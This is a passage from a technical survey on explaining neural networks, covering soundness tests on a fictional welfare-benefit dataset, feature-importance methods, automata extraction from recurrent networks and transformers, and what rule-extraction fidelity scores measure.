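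They acknowledge that random reversals are a crude stand-in for real inconsistency, which might affect the verdicts or whole groups of related facts. A more serious limitation is that the experiments damaged the data but left the experts' knowledge intact. Whoever built the tailored cases still knew all five issues and how each one worked. They concede that in that situation, a program that simply applied the model would beat the network on accuracy, soundness and explanation. Aikenhead raised much the same objection to the 1993 design.

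The method would be most useful where experts know some of the conditions but cannot write down the whole rule. None of these experiments covers that case, though it seems feasible. Building the age test as Steging and colleagues did requires knowing the other five conditions, because the test cases must satisfy them. But a tester who knew only the pensionable age could take the records of real claimants who rightly received the benefit, change their age to 30, and check that the network's output changes to "no". That is the right answer whatever the other conditions are. Such a test can show that a network fails to apply a condition, but only if someone already knows that condition.

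### Whether feature importance can replace the tests

Methods that rank a network's inputs by importance seem to offer a way to avoid the work of building test sets. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied two of the most widely used such methods to the benefit networks, whose faults they already knew.

LIME makes many small changes to one case, records the network's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those outputs. The weights show which inputs mattered near that case. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In effect, it reveals a case's inputs one at a time and measures how far each one moves the network's output, averaged over the different orders in which the inputs could be revealed.

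The averaging lets SHAP detect combinations of inputs that Bench-Capon's reversed network missed. In a network that applies the distance condition correctly, distance changes the output a lot in orders where patient type comes first, and patient type does the same in orders where distance comes first, so both inputs receive some credit.

The researchers ran SHAP on 500 ordinary test cases and averaged the results. LIME cannot combine its explanations, so they checked 120 individually and found nothing that contradicted SHAP. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, the fault was visible in the ranking, where sex and patient type were not among the top 20 inputs and distance ranked no higher than the noise. Someone who knew the benefit rules would have seen at once that something was missing.

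Flaws in the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases were harder to detect. SHAP ranked distance and patient type as important, along with nearly all the other relevant inputs. Sex ranked low, as it should, because it matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. The rationale looked sound from this ranking, yet the network scored 64% on the distance test, where accepting everybody would score 50%. It had begun to use distance and patient type, but not correctly. A ranking by average size of effect cannot distinguish a distance limit of 50 miles from one of 20, and it could look much the same if the network applied the limit to only one type of patient.

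A single explanation might have raised more suspicion than the average did. For one eligible claimant, an 84-year-old woman visiting an out-patient 74 miles away, both methods gave distance and patient type little weight in this same network. But a reviewer would see the problem only if they knew that 74 miles should count in her favour. Steging and colleagues concluded that such methods can reveal an unsound rationale but cannot guarantee that a rationale is sound.

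This result counts against lists of important inputs, but it doesn't directly apply to extracted rules. A rule has to specify how distance and patient type combine and where the limit lies, so a reader could compare it with the real condition. Nobody in these experiments extracted rules from the networks to test whether that comparison would have worked.

### Readable rules from the same data

Other researchers have used the benefit data to test programs that learn readable rules directly from cases, without a network. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, ran a standard rule learner, CN2, on 70% of a set of 2,400 claimants. The team members who ran it did not know the benefit's conditions. CN2 produced six rules that were 99% accurate both on these claimants and on the remaining 30%. Four captured the conditions on capital, marriage and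 absence and the lower of the two pensionable ages, though the capital limit was slightly off. A fifth covered one of the ten pairs of missed contributions that disqualify a claimant. The sixth, which refused anyone over 89, was false. None of the six covered either distance rule.

So the gap between accuracy and soundness doesn't come from the opacity of networks. Readable rules change how easily a person can find the fault. Most people would question the rule about claimants over 89 without having seen the regulations. The missing distance rules are harder to notice, because nothing in the six rules suggests that they should be there.

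Možina and colleagues then added domain knowledge gradually. Their program found the training case it most often got wrong in repeated trials, and an expert explained why that claimant had been refused, for instance because the distance was too great for an in-patient. The program then had to find a rule that included the expert's reasons. After seven explained cases, the false rule was gone and both distance rules had appeared, with a limit of 735 instead of 750 (this version of the data used a larger scale). Accuracy was 99.8%, with one error in 720. The expert did not have to state the whole rule or choose which cases to explain.

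The procedure stops when no errors remain in cases like the training cases, so, like ordinary testing, it can miss errors that such cases don't reveal. When it stopped, the program had only two of the ten contribution pairs right, with three narrower rules in place of the other eight. It also had not learned that sex matters. The researchers found that every man between 60 and 65 in the training data also failed some other condition, so no learner could have discovered the separate pensionable age from those cases alone. An age test like the one in the replication would have exposed this gap immediately.

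Different learners tend to miss different conditions. The contribution condition is an M-of-N rule, which suits a network because a network adds up its inputs. A program limited to plain if-then rules needs ten of them to express it. Another rule learner, included in Možina and colleagues' comparison, left out contributions entirely and found only half of the distance condition. But every method they compared had trouble with the distance condition, so if two methods both treat distance as irrelevant, they may merely share a weakness.

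Disagreement can be more useful, as Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen found in *Argument Based Moderation of Benefit Assessment*, which used a related fictional benefit for pensioners' housing costs. They imagined two offices that each misread a different rule, so that a third of the decisions in each office's records were wrong. Two programs, each using only one office's records, argued over new claims by citing patterns from past decisions. On average they reached the right answer in 92% to 96% of cases, depending on which program argued for the claimant. A simple decision tree trained on the pooled records did equally well, so the accuracy may not be due to the arguing. In a separate test, only about one case in 300 was decided wrongly regardless of which program argued for the claimant. Sending an expert the cases where swapping the programs' roles changed the answer would therefore catch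 nearly all the errors. This works only if the offices make different mistakes, and the expert would have to check about a fifth of the claims.

### From generated cases towards real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from generated cases, so the researchers chose how often claimants fail several conditions at once, and the size of every effect above depends on that choice. A test set drawn from real files would sometimes count a network's correct answer as an error, because real decisions contain mistakes. Možina and colleagues cite Dutch research suggesting that more than 20% of routine benefit decisions may be wrong.

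Recent work has moved from tables of facts to text, though mostly still with generated cases. In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (December 2025), Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues had a language model write case descriptions from the benefit and tort data. Neural networks extracted the facts from each description, and a second program learned rules with exceptions from those facts. The system classified cases better than simple baselines, but not as well as language models trained specifically for the task. Its rules were hard to use. For tort law, which can be stated correctly in five lines, it produced dozens of exceptions, some with eight conditions. These rules were long and tangled even when the program received the correct facts.

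A short excerpt in that paper includes a rule that domain knowledge can quickly show to be wrong. The rule imposes a duty to repair when there is damage and a relevant breach of statute, *unless* the act caused the damage. Even a reader without legal training can see that causing the damage should not be a defence. Under this rule, there is no duty in the paper's worked example, but the paper's data sample lists a case with identical facts and the opposite answer. The excerpt may be a simplified illustration and not the program's real output.

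Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, tested language models on problems with known answers. They generated puzzles in which one witness makes a statement, a second accuses the first of lying, a third accuses the second, and so on. In a simple chain, one should believe the first witness exactly when the number of witnesses is odd. GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, got 54% right on chains of up to 25 witnesses, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 52%. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in this study, but the design is still usable because a program can generate new puzzles of any length that no model has seen in training. The test checks only the final answers, so it doesn't show how a model reached them.

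With real cases, researchers have had to rely on experts' judgement of individual decisions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compares explanations of real human rights cases with expert opinion. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) comes closer to a targeted test. It studies programs that predict the outcome of UK Employment Tribunal claims from the tribunal's written decisions. Judges write these decisions after making up their minds, so the description of the facts can reveal the outcome. A human expert marked 289 of 1,128 test claims (25.6%) as leaking the outcome. The study then tests whether the programs do better on claims with such cues, and whether they still perform well once the cues are gone. The expert has to recognise phrases that reveal the outcome, which is much easier than stating the conditions under which an employment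 claim succeeds.

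## Automata extracted from networks trained on known languages

Nobody extracted rules from the benefit networks to compare them with the real conditions, but researchers have often made that comparison for networks trained on *formal languages*. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as "all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s". An experimenter can write such a rule as a finite automaton, train a network on labelled strings, and extract a second automaton from the network. A computer can then reduce both to their smallest form and check whether they are identical.

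The usual benchmark is a set of seven small languages that Tomita published in 1982. The first contains only strings of 1s, the fourth contains every string without three 0s in a row, and the fifth contains every string with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. None needs an automaton with more than five states.

### Finding states in a network

As a table, the two-state automaton for an even number of 1s looks like this:

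| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accept if the string ends here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | No |

The automaton reads 1011 by moving to "odd", staying there, returning to "even" and ending in "odd", so it rejects the string. The strings 0, 11 and 1010 all lead to "even", and the automaton doesn't need to distinguish them because no continuation added to all three would make it accept one and reject another. Automata theory defines states this way, so two strings lead to the same state exactly when every possible continuation gives the same result for both.

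A recurrent network has a list of hidden activations after each symbol instead of such a table, and these activations can take a practically unlimited number of values. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) attributes the first extraction method to Giles and colleagues' work in 1991 and 1992. The method runs many strings through the network, records the activations after every symbol, and groups similar ones. Each group becomes a state. Suppose a network with two hidden units has activations near (0.9, 0.1) after 0, 11 and 1010, and near (0.1, 0.9) after 1, 10 and 111. The method forms two groups, finds that reading a 1 always moves the network from one group to the other, and returns the table above.

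### The 1993 objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that this method can find a finite automaton in a network that doesn't contain one. Grouping assumes that similar activations lead to similar later behaviour, and in some networks they don't. Kolen describes a network with three recurrent units that receives no input and outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is below zero. A thousand starting points, all within 0.01 of a common centre, moved together at first. By the seventh step some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole range of activations the network reaches. This is called *sensitivity to initial conditions*.

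One of Kolen's smaller examples is easy to follow by hand. A number between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses any whole part:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t \bmod 1$$

The output is A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. Two starting points that differ by 0.001 give these sequences:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
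| From 0.200 | 0.200 A | 0.400 B | 0.800 C | 0.600 B | 0.200 A | 0.400 B | 0.800 C | 0.600 B |
| From 0.201 | 0.201 A | 0.402 B | 0.804 C | 0.608 B | 0.216 A | 0.432 B | 0.864 C | 0.728 C |

Comparing only the first seven outputs would put both starting points in the same state. If we use A, B and C as the groups, the extracted machine looks random even though the system is deterministic. Any number below 1/3 doubles to a number below 2/3, so A is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by B. Smaller groups only delay the problem. With a thousand groups, each 0.001 wide, the numbers in a single group still spread over the whole range within ten steps.

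Kolen's other objection is that the machine depends on how the observer measures the system, so two observers can correctly describe the same system with different machines. For example, a wheel with a white dot might make a quarter turn between glances, so that the dot appears at the upper right, upper left, lower left and lower right in turn. An observer who notes only "right" or "left" records right, left, left, right, repeated, and needs a machine with four states to reproduce the sequence. Another, who notes only whether the dot is in the upper right or lower left corner, records yes, no, yes, no, and needs two states.

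Kolen's own version uses many wheels turning at different speeds. With two regions, each wheel produces a run of "right" and then a run of "left" of nearly the same length. Since some wheels turn very slowly, the runs can be arbitrarily long, and no finite automaton can keep an unlimited count. If the observer adds a third region in the middle, each wheel produces three matching runs, which require a still more powerful kind of grammar. Kolen concluded that the "researcher's bias" makes such a system equivalent to a finite automaton. This version depends on pooling wheels of different speeds, but the quarter-turn wheel shows that the number of states can depend on the observer even for a single wheel.

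### What the objection threatens

The objection challenges the claim that the automaton is inside the network, meaning that the network moves among a few internal conditions that match the automaton's states. A tidy diagram is poor evidence for this, because a clustering algorithm returns clusters whatever activations it receives.

Claims about the network's outputs are safer. A trained network starts every string from the same activations and computes its answer without randomness, so a finite tree with one state per string can reproduce its answers on all strings up to any chosen length. The observer's choice of measurement also matters less, because every observer sees the same accept and reject answers. Kolen conceded that the internal dynamics may not matter to an engineer who wants only the automaton and discards the network. But as the doubling example shows, an automaton that matches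 the network on every short string can fail on longer ones, when activations in the same group separate.

Kolen did not show how often trained networks behave like these examples. According to Ginn and colleagues, Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a language recognisable by a finite automaton must organise its activations to correspond to that automaton. The objection therefore applies mainly to networks that have not robustly learned such a language. This is only partly reassuring, because people often extract an automaton to find out what the network has learned.

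### Defining states by their consequences

Later methods grouped activations by what the network does after them, rather than by distance alone. Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines the aim of extraction as a more transparent model that mimics the network to a satisfactory degree. A model can meet this definition even if its states do not exist inside the network.

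Jacobsson's method, CrySSMEx, starts with a single state that covers every activation. It splits a state if the state gives different outputs or if the same input leads from it to different next states. It then merges any states that the recorded data do not distinguish, and repeats both steps until no ambiguity remains. Until then, each transition has a probability, so the kind of instability Kolen described appears as an uncertain transition.

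Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in a simplified English with 30 words and punctuation marks. They used 200 sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". After the word "woman", an early machine had a 4% chance of moving to a state that predicted the end of the sentence, even where that would be ungrammatical. The network never made this mistake. The same machine allowed relative clauses to nest without limit, although every sentence used to extract it had just one relative clause. Even the final machine is guaranteed to be unambiguous only on the recorded sentences.

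### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, let the program choose which strings to try. They adapted L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher who answers questions. The trained network takes the teacher's place:

1. The program runs short strings through the network and records the answers in a table. It treats two strings as the same state if they get the same answers with every ending tried so far.
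2. It builds the smallest automaton that fits the table.
3. It builds a second, rougher automaton by grouping the network's activations, with everything in one group at first. It then explores both automata in parallel, starting with the shortest strings.
4. If it reaches a string on which the first automaton and the network disagree, that string is a counterexample. The program adds it to the table and goes back to step 1.
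5. If one group of activations corresponds to two states of the first automaton, the program finds an ending that should separate those states and tries it on the network. Either the network contradicts the first automaton, which gives a counterexample, or the group was too broad and the program splits it.

The loop stops when the two automata agree or time runs out. For a network that has learned the even-number rule, five strings are enough to build the correct automaton. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 11, and rejects 1 and 10. The first 1 must therefore lead to a second state, and another 1 leads back to the start state.

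Step 5 applies the definition of a state that Kolen had criticized earlier methods for not using, though only for the endings the program tries. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and every state in the first automaton is based on answers the network gave. But two automata can agree with each other and both differ from the network. In one run, the loop stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. Proving that an automaton matches the network on every string would require a different kind of method.

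The program recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages, in under two seconds each. It also recovered the exact target from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. For comparison, Weiss and colleagues tried a 1996 method that divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals. Two intervals for each of 50 hidden units give $2^{50}$ possible groups, about a quadrillion. On networks trained on ten-state languages, this method often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing.

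The loop was most useful on networks that seemed perfect. The three networks in the table below had scored 100% on 20,000 or 40,000 training strings and on 2,000 test strings.

| What the network should accept | A string it wrongly accepted | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | `25.net` | No @ sign |
| Lists in square brackets, with items separated by commas | `[S,,` | No closing bracket |
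| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters allowed among them | `aca11` | No 2, 3, 4 or 5 |

The program found the email error within about five seconds, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network, trained on balanced parentheses, accepted a deeply nested string with unmatched parentheses, although it had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings.

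These cases bear on Bench-Capon's conclusion. The program found `25.net` without any knowledge of email addresses, starting from only one valid and one invalid string. But it reports disagreements between the automaton and the network, and the network is often right. Eight strings are listed for the email network, including the valid address supplied at the start, and the network misclassified three of them. Picking out those three takes domain knowledge, though much less than writing down the rule would, since anyone who uses email can see that `25.net` is not a valid address.

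The extracted automaton was little help in that case. After about three minutes it had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. For the list network, the program extracted an automaton with 441 states that matched the network on every sampled string, but few people could compare an automaton that large with a rule they know. So the method produces a short, readable automaton mainly when the network has learned a simple rule, and otherwise its most useful product is the list of errors.

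### When the states are really there

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with a tree that has a state for each prefix of the sampled strings. They merge two states if the network classifies them the same way and their activations point in nearly the same direction. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton process strings longer than any in the sample. With 300 sampled strings, the method found the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in all five trials and for the seventh in three of five. Standard clustering also succeeded on the first six but was only 57% accurate on the seventh.

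The analyst chooses how similar two activations must be before the program merges them, so Kolen's point about measurement applies. On the second Tomita language, which consists of repetitions of "ab", a loose threshold produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A very strict threshold produced a correct automaton with many redundant states, which a standard algorithm reduced to the two that the language needs. The number of groups therefore depended on the analyst's threshold, but once the threshold was strict enough, the reduced automaton was correct.

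Longer training also made extraction easier. Two versions of a network for the sixth language, saved after 2 and 20 rounds of training, were both 100% accurate, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings with the later version. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that further training compresses the network's activations until those that represent the same state nearly coincide.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched this happen. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to tell whether the number of 1s is even or odd, using every string up to length 10, and extracted an automaton after each round of training. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and at that moment the network became accurate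 on strings of every length they tested, up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of activations that merged had the same correct answers for every continuation in the data. The final automaton still had many more states than it needed, but it reduced to the two-state table at the start of this section.

This is the best evidence that a network can contain an automaton, because the activations converged without the analyst forcing them into groups. They converged only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise, the network still fitted its training strings perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of length 100. A finite automaton for the even-number rule would then have described the task but not the network.

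Automata are harder to extract from networks trained on natural data. Ginn and colleagues worked with *transducers*, which are automata that write an output as they read, such as one that turns "run" into "runs". The internal states of networks trained in the usual way did not form clearly separated groups on such data, so the team changed the training to encourage finite-state behaviour. The extracted transducers matched hand-written ones in Cebuano and Tajik, at 86.5% and 93.8% accuracy, but in Tagalog they reached 38%, against 78% for the hand-written one. An expert needed about forty hours to write one by hand. Kolen's objection does not apply to this use, because the network is only a means of producing the transducer. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends state merging to networks whose inputs are numbers instead of a short list of symbols.

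### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process all the symbols of a string together, without passing a state from one symbol to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) approximated a transformer with a machine that does pass a state along, then extracted an automaton from that machine. They acknowledge that the state transitions are more of a "simulation" than an accurate description of how the transformer works.

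Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the query-and-counterexample loop directly to small transformers. They trained the transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For most of the simple languages, the transformers learned the rule and the loop recovered it. The exception was determining whether the number of 1s was odd or even. On the last ten positions of the long strings, the transformers were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. The loop still returned the correct two-state automaton in two of three runs, evidently because it had examined only short strings, where the transformer was accurate.

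Like the debt rule for the loan network, that automaton describes the domain correctly but not the network. A reader who checked it only against the known language would approve a transformer that fails on long strings. Testing on long strings exposes the problem, because the extracted automata predicted the transformers' answers on those strings only about half the time.

Extraction also exposed a fault when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid strings. Some of the extracted automata lacked the state for strings that have already broken the rule. For the language of strings made up only of 1s, the automaton matched the transformer perfectly, but on the long test strings both were right for about the first ten positions on average and wrong on all of the last ten. A commonly used score can still be perfect in such cases, because it ignores everything after the first symbol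 the transformer marks as invalid. The cause is similar to that of the faults in the benefit networks, where the training data also did not show what should happen when the condition fails. Anyone who knows the language can see from the automaton which state is missing.

Larger automata seem to be harder for transformers to learn. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from very large known automata representing board games and city maps. The transformers did not reconstruct the automata.

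*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to Kolen's warning. X trained small transformers on sequences from a process that moves between four hidden states with known probabilities and emits one of six symbols at each step. X then sorted the transformers' activations into four groups, estimated the probabilities of moving between groups, and measured their distance from the true probabilities, with zero being a perfect match. X repeated the procedure on untrained transformers and on trained ones with the group labels shuffled.

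| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy setting, an untrained network yields almost as good a state machine as a trained one, probably because its activations already reflect the latest symbols, which nearly determine the state. Someone who saw only the first column might think the network had learned the machine. A similar question arises for the 1,000-unit network that Jacobsson and colleagues analysed, because its recurrent connections had random weights that training never changed. The word history it retained therefore did not come from learning, although the layers that used that history were trained.

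To test whether the states affect the output, X replaced a transformer's activations at one position with the average for a chosen group. In the easy and medium settings, this moved the predictions towards those the chosen state should produce, while inserting the wrong group's average did not. In the hard setting, the right and wrong groups' averages worked equally well. X finds no support for literal discrete states even where the test succeeds. Recurrent networks can also work without discrete states. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes networks that imitate a process with discrete states through continuous orbits sustained by noise, similar to Kolen's wheel.

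X's method took the true number of states as input and used the known states to label the groups. Nobody has that information for ordinary language, and X argues that a test there would need a candidate state specified independently of the network.

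## What fidelity scores measure, from the first surveys to deep networks

When a network is trained on a formal language, a computer can compare the extracted automaton with the correct one. Banks and hospitals have no known correct rule to compare against, so researchers who extract rules from networks trained on their data usually report fidelity, the share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer. How well rules with 95% fidelity describe the network depends on which cases they disagree on and which cases the test set contains.

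### What limited the early methods

Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) describes in detail the flaws of the first generation of methods. Searching every combination of conditions took too long, so each method limited the search, and the limits led to different kinds of errors. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method capped the number of conditions in a rule and tried only combinations that occurred in the training data. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when $x_1$ is true and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all false, and the cap allows two negated conditions. The method may then return "if $x_1$ and not $x_2$ and not $x_3$, then yes", which fails whenever $x_4$ is true. Gallant's method never accepted a false rule. It fixed the inputs named in the rule, let the others take any value, and calculated the range of possible activations. But it treated the hidden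 units as if they varied independently, so it rejected some true rules and returned narrower ones than necessary in their place.

Other methods changed the network to make extraction easier. One training procedure pushed every weight towards −6, 0 or 6, so that each unit could be read as a single rule. Craven objected that a specially trained network is a different learner from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network is more accurate, readable rules from the special one don't explain the ordinary one.

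Size was also a problem. Methods that wrote rules for every hidden unit produced more rules for a larger network, even when it had learned nothing more complicated. Few of them let the user give up some fidelity for a shorter description. Craven also noticed that the methods with the fewest restrictions on the network tended to cope worst with large problems. Part of the difficulty is inherent. Zhou cites a proof by Golea that extracting rules from a network is NP-hard in many cases, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in general. Golea showed the same for learning rules directly from data, so skipping the network does not avoid the difficulty.

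Progress towards larger networks was slow. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues observed in *The truth will come to light* (1998) that most techniques until then had dealt with feedforward networks. Only one of the 14 algorithms that Hailesilassie listed in 2016 was designed for networks with many layers, and in 2023 El Mekkaoui and colleagues still found that most methods suited shallow networks.

### Trepan's queries

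Craven and Shavlik's Trepan avoided most of these restrictions by treating extraction as a learning problem in which the network answers questions. It grows its decision tree where the tree and the network disagree most, by splitting the branch $n$ with the largest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the branch. A branch that 20% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, costs the tree two percentage points and gets attention before a branch that 1% of cases reach with 50% fidelity. In their experiments Craven and Shavlik had Trepan examine at least 1,000 cases, recorded or invented, before choosing each test. They limited each tree to 15 tests.

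Trepan generates cases by drawing each input separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, so it can break up inputs that normally go together. For the lender whose debt-free applicants nearly all owned homes, Trepan would generate home owners with unpaid debts and probably reveal that the network relies on home ownership. This is an advantage over a tree fitted only to recorded cases, but ordinary fidelity scores barely reflect it because such applicants hardly ever appear in the test set.

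Craven explains that Trepan aims for high fidelity where real cases are likely to fall, because a short tree often can't describe a network well everywhere. A Trepan tree is therefore not guaranteed to match the network on cases where the two haven't been compared.

### How fidelity and accuracy constrain each other

Zhou argued in 2004 that when a network gets a test case wrong, the rules extracted from it lose accuracy if they copy the mistake and fidelity if they correct it. Zhou's own team had published an algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one setting and the reverse with another, and had not said which setting to prefer. Zhou recommended ignoring fidelity when the goal is a good, readable classifier and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Several teams had reported that their rules were more accurate than the network. Zhou counted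 this against the rules when the goal is to understand the network, since they can't be showing how it works.

The trade-off has exact limits when there are two possible answers. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy, $f$ the fidelity of the rules and $r$ their accuracy, all measured on the same cases. With two answers, rules that disagree with a wrong network must be right. Let $c$ be the share of cases on which the rules correct the network in this way. The rules and the network disagree on a share $1-f$ of the cases, so on the remaining $1-f-c$ the rules spoil a right answer. Starting from the network's accuracy, adding the corrections and subtracting the spoiled answers gives

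$$r = a + c - (1 - f - c) = a + f - 1 + 2c$$

The corrections cannot be negative, and they cannot exceed either the network's errors, $1-a$, or the disagreements, $1-f$. Nor can the rules spoil more right answers than the network gives. Putting the smallest and largest possible $c$ into the formula gives

$$|a + f - 1| \;\le\; r \;\le\; 1 - |a - f|$$

If a network has 90% accuracy and the rules have 98% fidelity, then in 1,000 cases the network makes 100 errors and the rules differ from it on 20. The rules get 880 cases right if the network was right on all 20, and 920 if it was wrong on all 20, so their accuracy $r$ lies between 0.88 and 0.92. With perfect fidelity, $r$ must equal the network's accuracy $a$, which is the extreme case of Zhou's dilemma.

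The formula also works backwards. When a paper reports all three figures, they determine $c$, and from $c$ one can calculate how many of the network's errors the rules reproduce. Craven and Shavlik didn't report that share for Trepan, but it follows from their results:

| Data | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Network errors that the tree copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
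| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |

The trees were small, with 9 to 12 tests on average, and more accurate than trees that standard programs learned from the data alone. How well they explained the networks varied widely. The promoter tree correctly classified three in five of the sequences that the network had misclassified, so it could not explain those errors.

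In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) directly measured fidelity on the networks' errors, using trees extracted by a simplified Trepan that generates no new cases. For a network that judged whether cars were acceptable, the tree matched the network on 95.1% of the whole test set and 38.5% of the network's errors. These percentages fit a test set of 346 cars with 13 errors, of which the tree reproduced 5. On the other three datasets, fidelity on errors was between 86% and 90%, also lower than on the full test sets. The formula above gives nearly the same values for all four datasets.

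Fidelity can also be compared with the network's accuracy, $a$, though papers seldom do this. The correct rule would agree with the network on exactly the cases the network gets right, so its fidelity would be $a$. This is why the debt rule scored 97% for the loan network. An extracted rule with a fidelity below $a$ matches the network less well than the correct answers do, which gives little reason to think it has captured anything specific to that network. Two of Trepan's four trees have a fidelity below $a$.

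### Conditions that rarely decide a case

A rule set can omit a condition that the network applies and lose almost no fidelity, because it differs from the network only on cases where that condition alone changes the answer. In the fictional welfare benefit, about 22 of 50,000 ordinary claimants fail only the distance condition. If a network applied all six conditions correctly and the extracted rules omitted distance, their fidelity would be about 99.96%.

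Fidelity is also about 99.96% for the reverse mistake, in which the network ignores distance but the extraction method returns the correct six-condition rule. That rule misleads a reviewer in the same way as the lender's debt rule.

There is roughly a 40% chance that a test set of 2,000 ordinary claimants would reveal neither mistake, and the score would then be 100%. Complete agreement on 2,000 cases shows only, with 95% confidence, that the disagreement rate is below about 0.15%, which is more than three times the rate at which distance alone decides a claim. A test set would need about 6,800 claimants to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. All these figures assume that future claimants resemble the test set.

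On a targeted test set where half the claimants fail on distance alone, fidelity would drop to 50% for both mistakes. The rules only have to match the network's outputs, so a tester can generate as many unusual cases as the computer can run, though the hard part is choosing which ones.

### Working through the layers

DeepRED, which Zilke developed for networks with many layers, works backwards from the output. It first builds decision trees that describe each answer in terms of activations in the last hidden layer, such as "if unit 3 is above 0.6 and unit 8 is below 0.2". It then describes each of those conditions in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only inputs are left. The number of rules can multiply at each layer. If a rule has three conditions and each needs ten rules to describe it, substituting them produces up to 1,000 combinations.

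*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. ECLAIRE first learns rules that predict the network's answer directly from each hidden layer. It then treats the whole "if" part of each rule as a single yes-or-no question and learns rules that answer it from the network's inputs. It combines all the resulting rules into one set and predicts by majority vote. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the data and the network, whereas DeepRED's grows exponentially.

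The team compared ECLAIRE with their updated version of DeepRED and with a standard decision-tree learner trained only on the network's inputs and outputs. The table gives the average fidelity and number of rules.

| Task | Inputs and answers only | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
| Breast cancer subtype | 93.0%, 22 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules |
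| Gamma-ray telescope | 85.4%, 58 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules |
| Particle detector | 94.1%, 151 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules |
| 26 letters | 60.3%, 468 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules |

ECLAIRE beats DeepRED on every row, though on large datasets DeepRED finished within the six-hour limit only with settings that drastically simplified its rules. DeepRED's 4.1% on the letters is what random guessing would achieve. On the particle data, ECLAIRE looked inside the network but gained only half a percentage point of fidelity over the plain tree learner, and it produced ten times as many rules.

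XOR is the one task where the right rule is known. Each case has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" when exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. The plain tree learner found nothing, because neither number is informative without the other. The same problem kept Bench-Capon's reversed network from picking up distance and patient type. ECLAIRE's rules rarely mention the eight irrelevant numbers, while a significant fraction of DeepRED's rules use them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as evidence that ECLAIRE captured the process behind the data better. That conclusion depends on comparing the rules with domain knowledge, which fidelity does not measure. But the network's accuracy was 96.6%, so the correct one-line rule would have had a fidelity of 96.6%, and it describes this network better than any of the extracted rule sets, including ECLAIRE's 87 rules.

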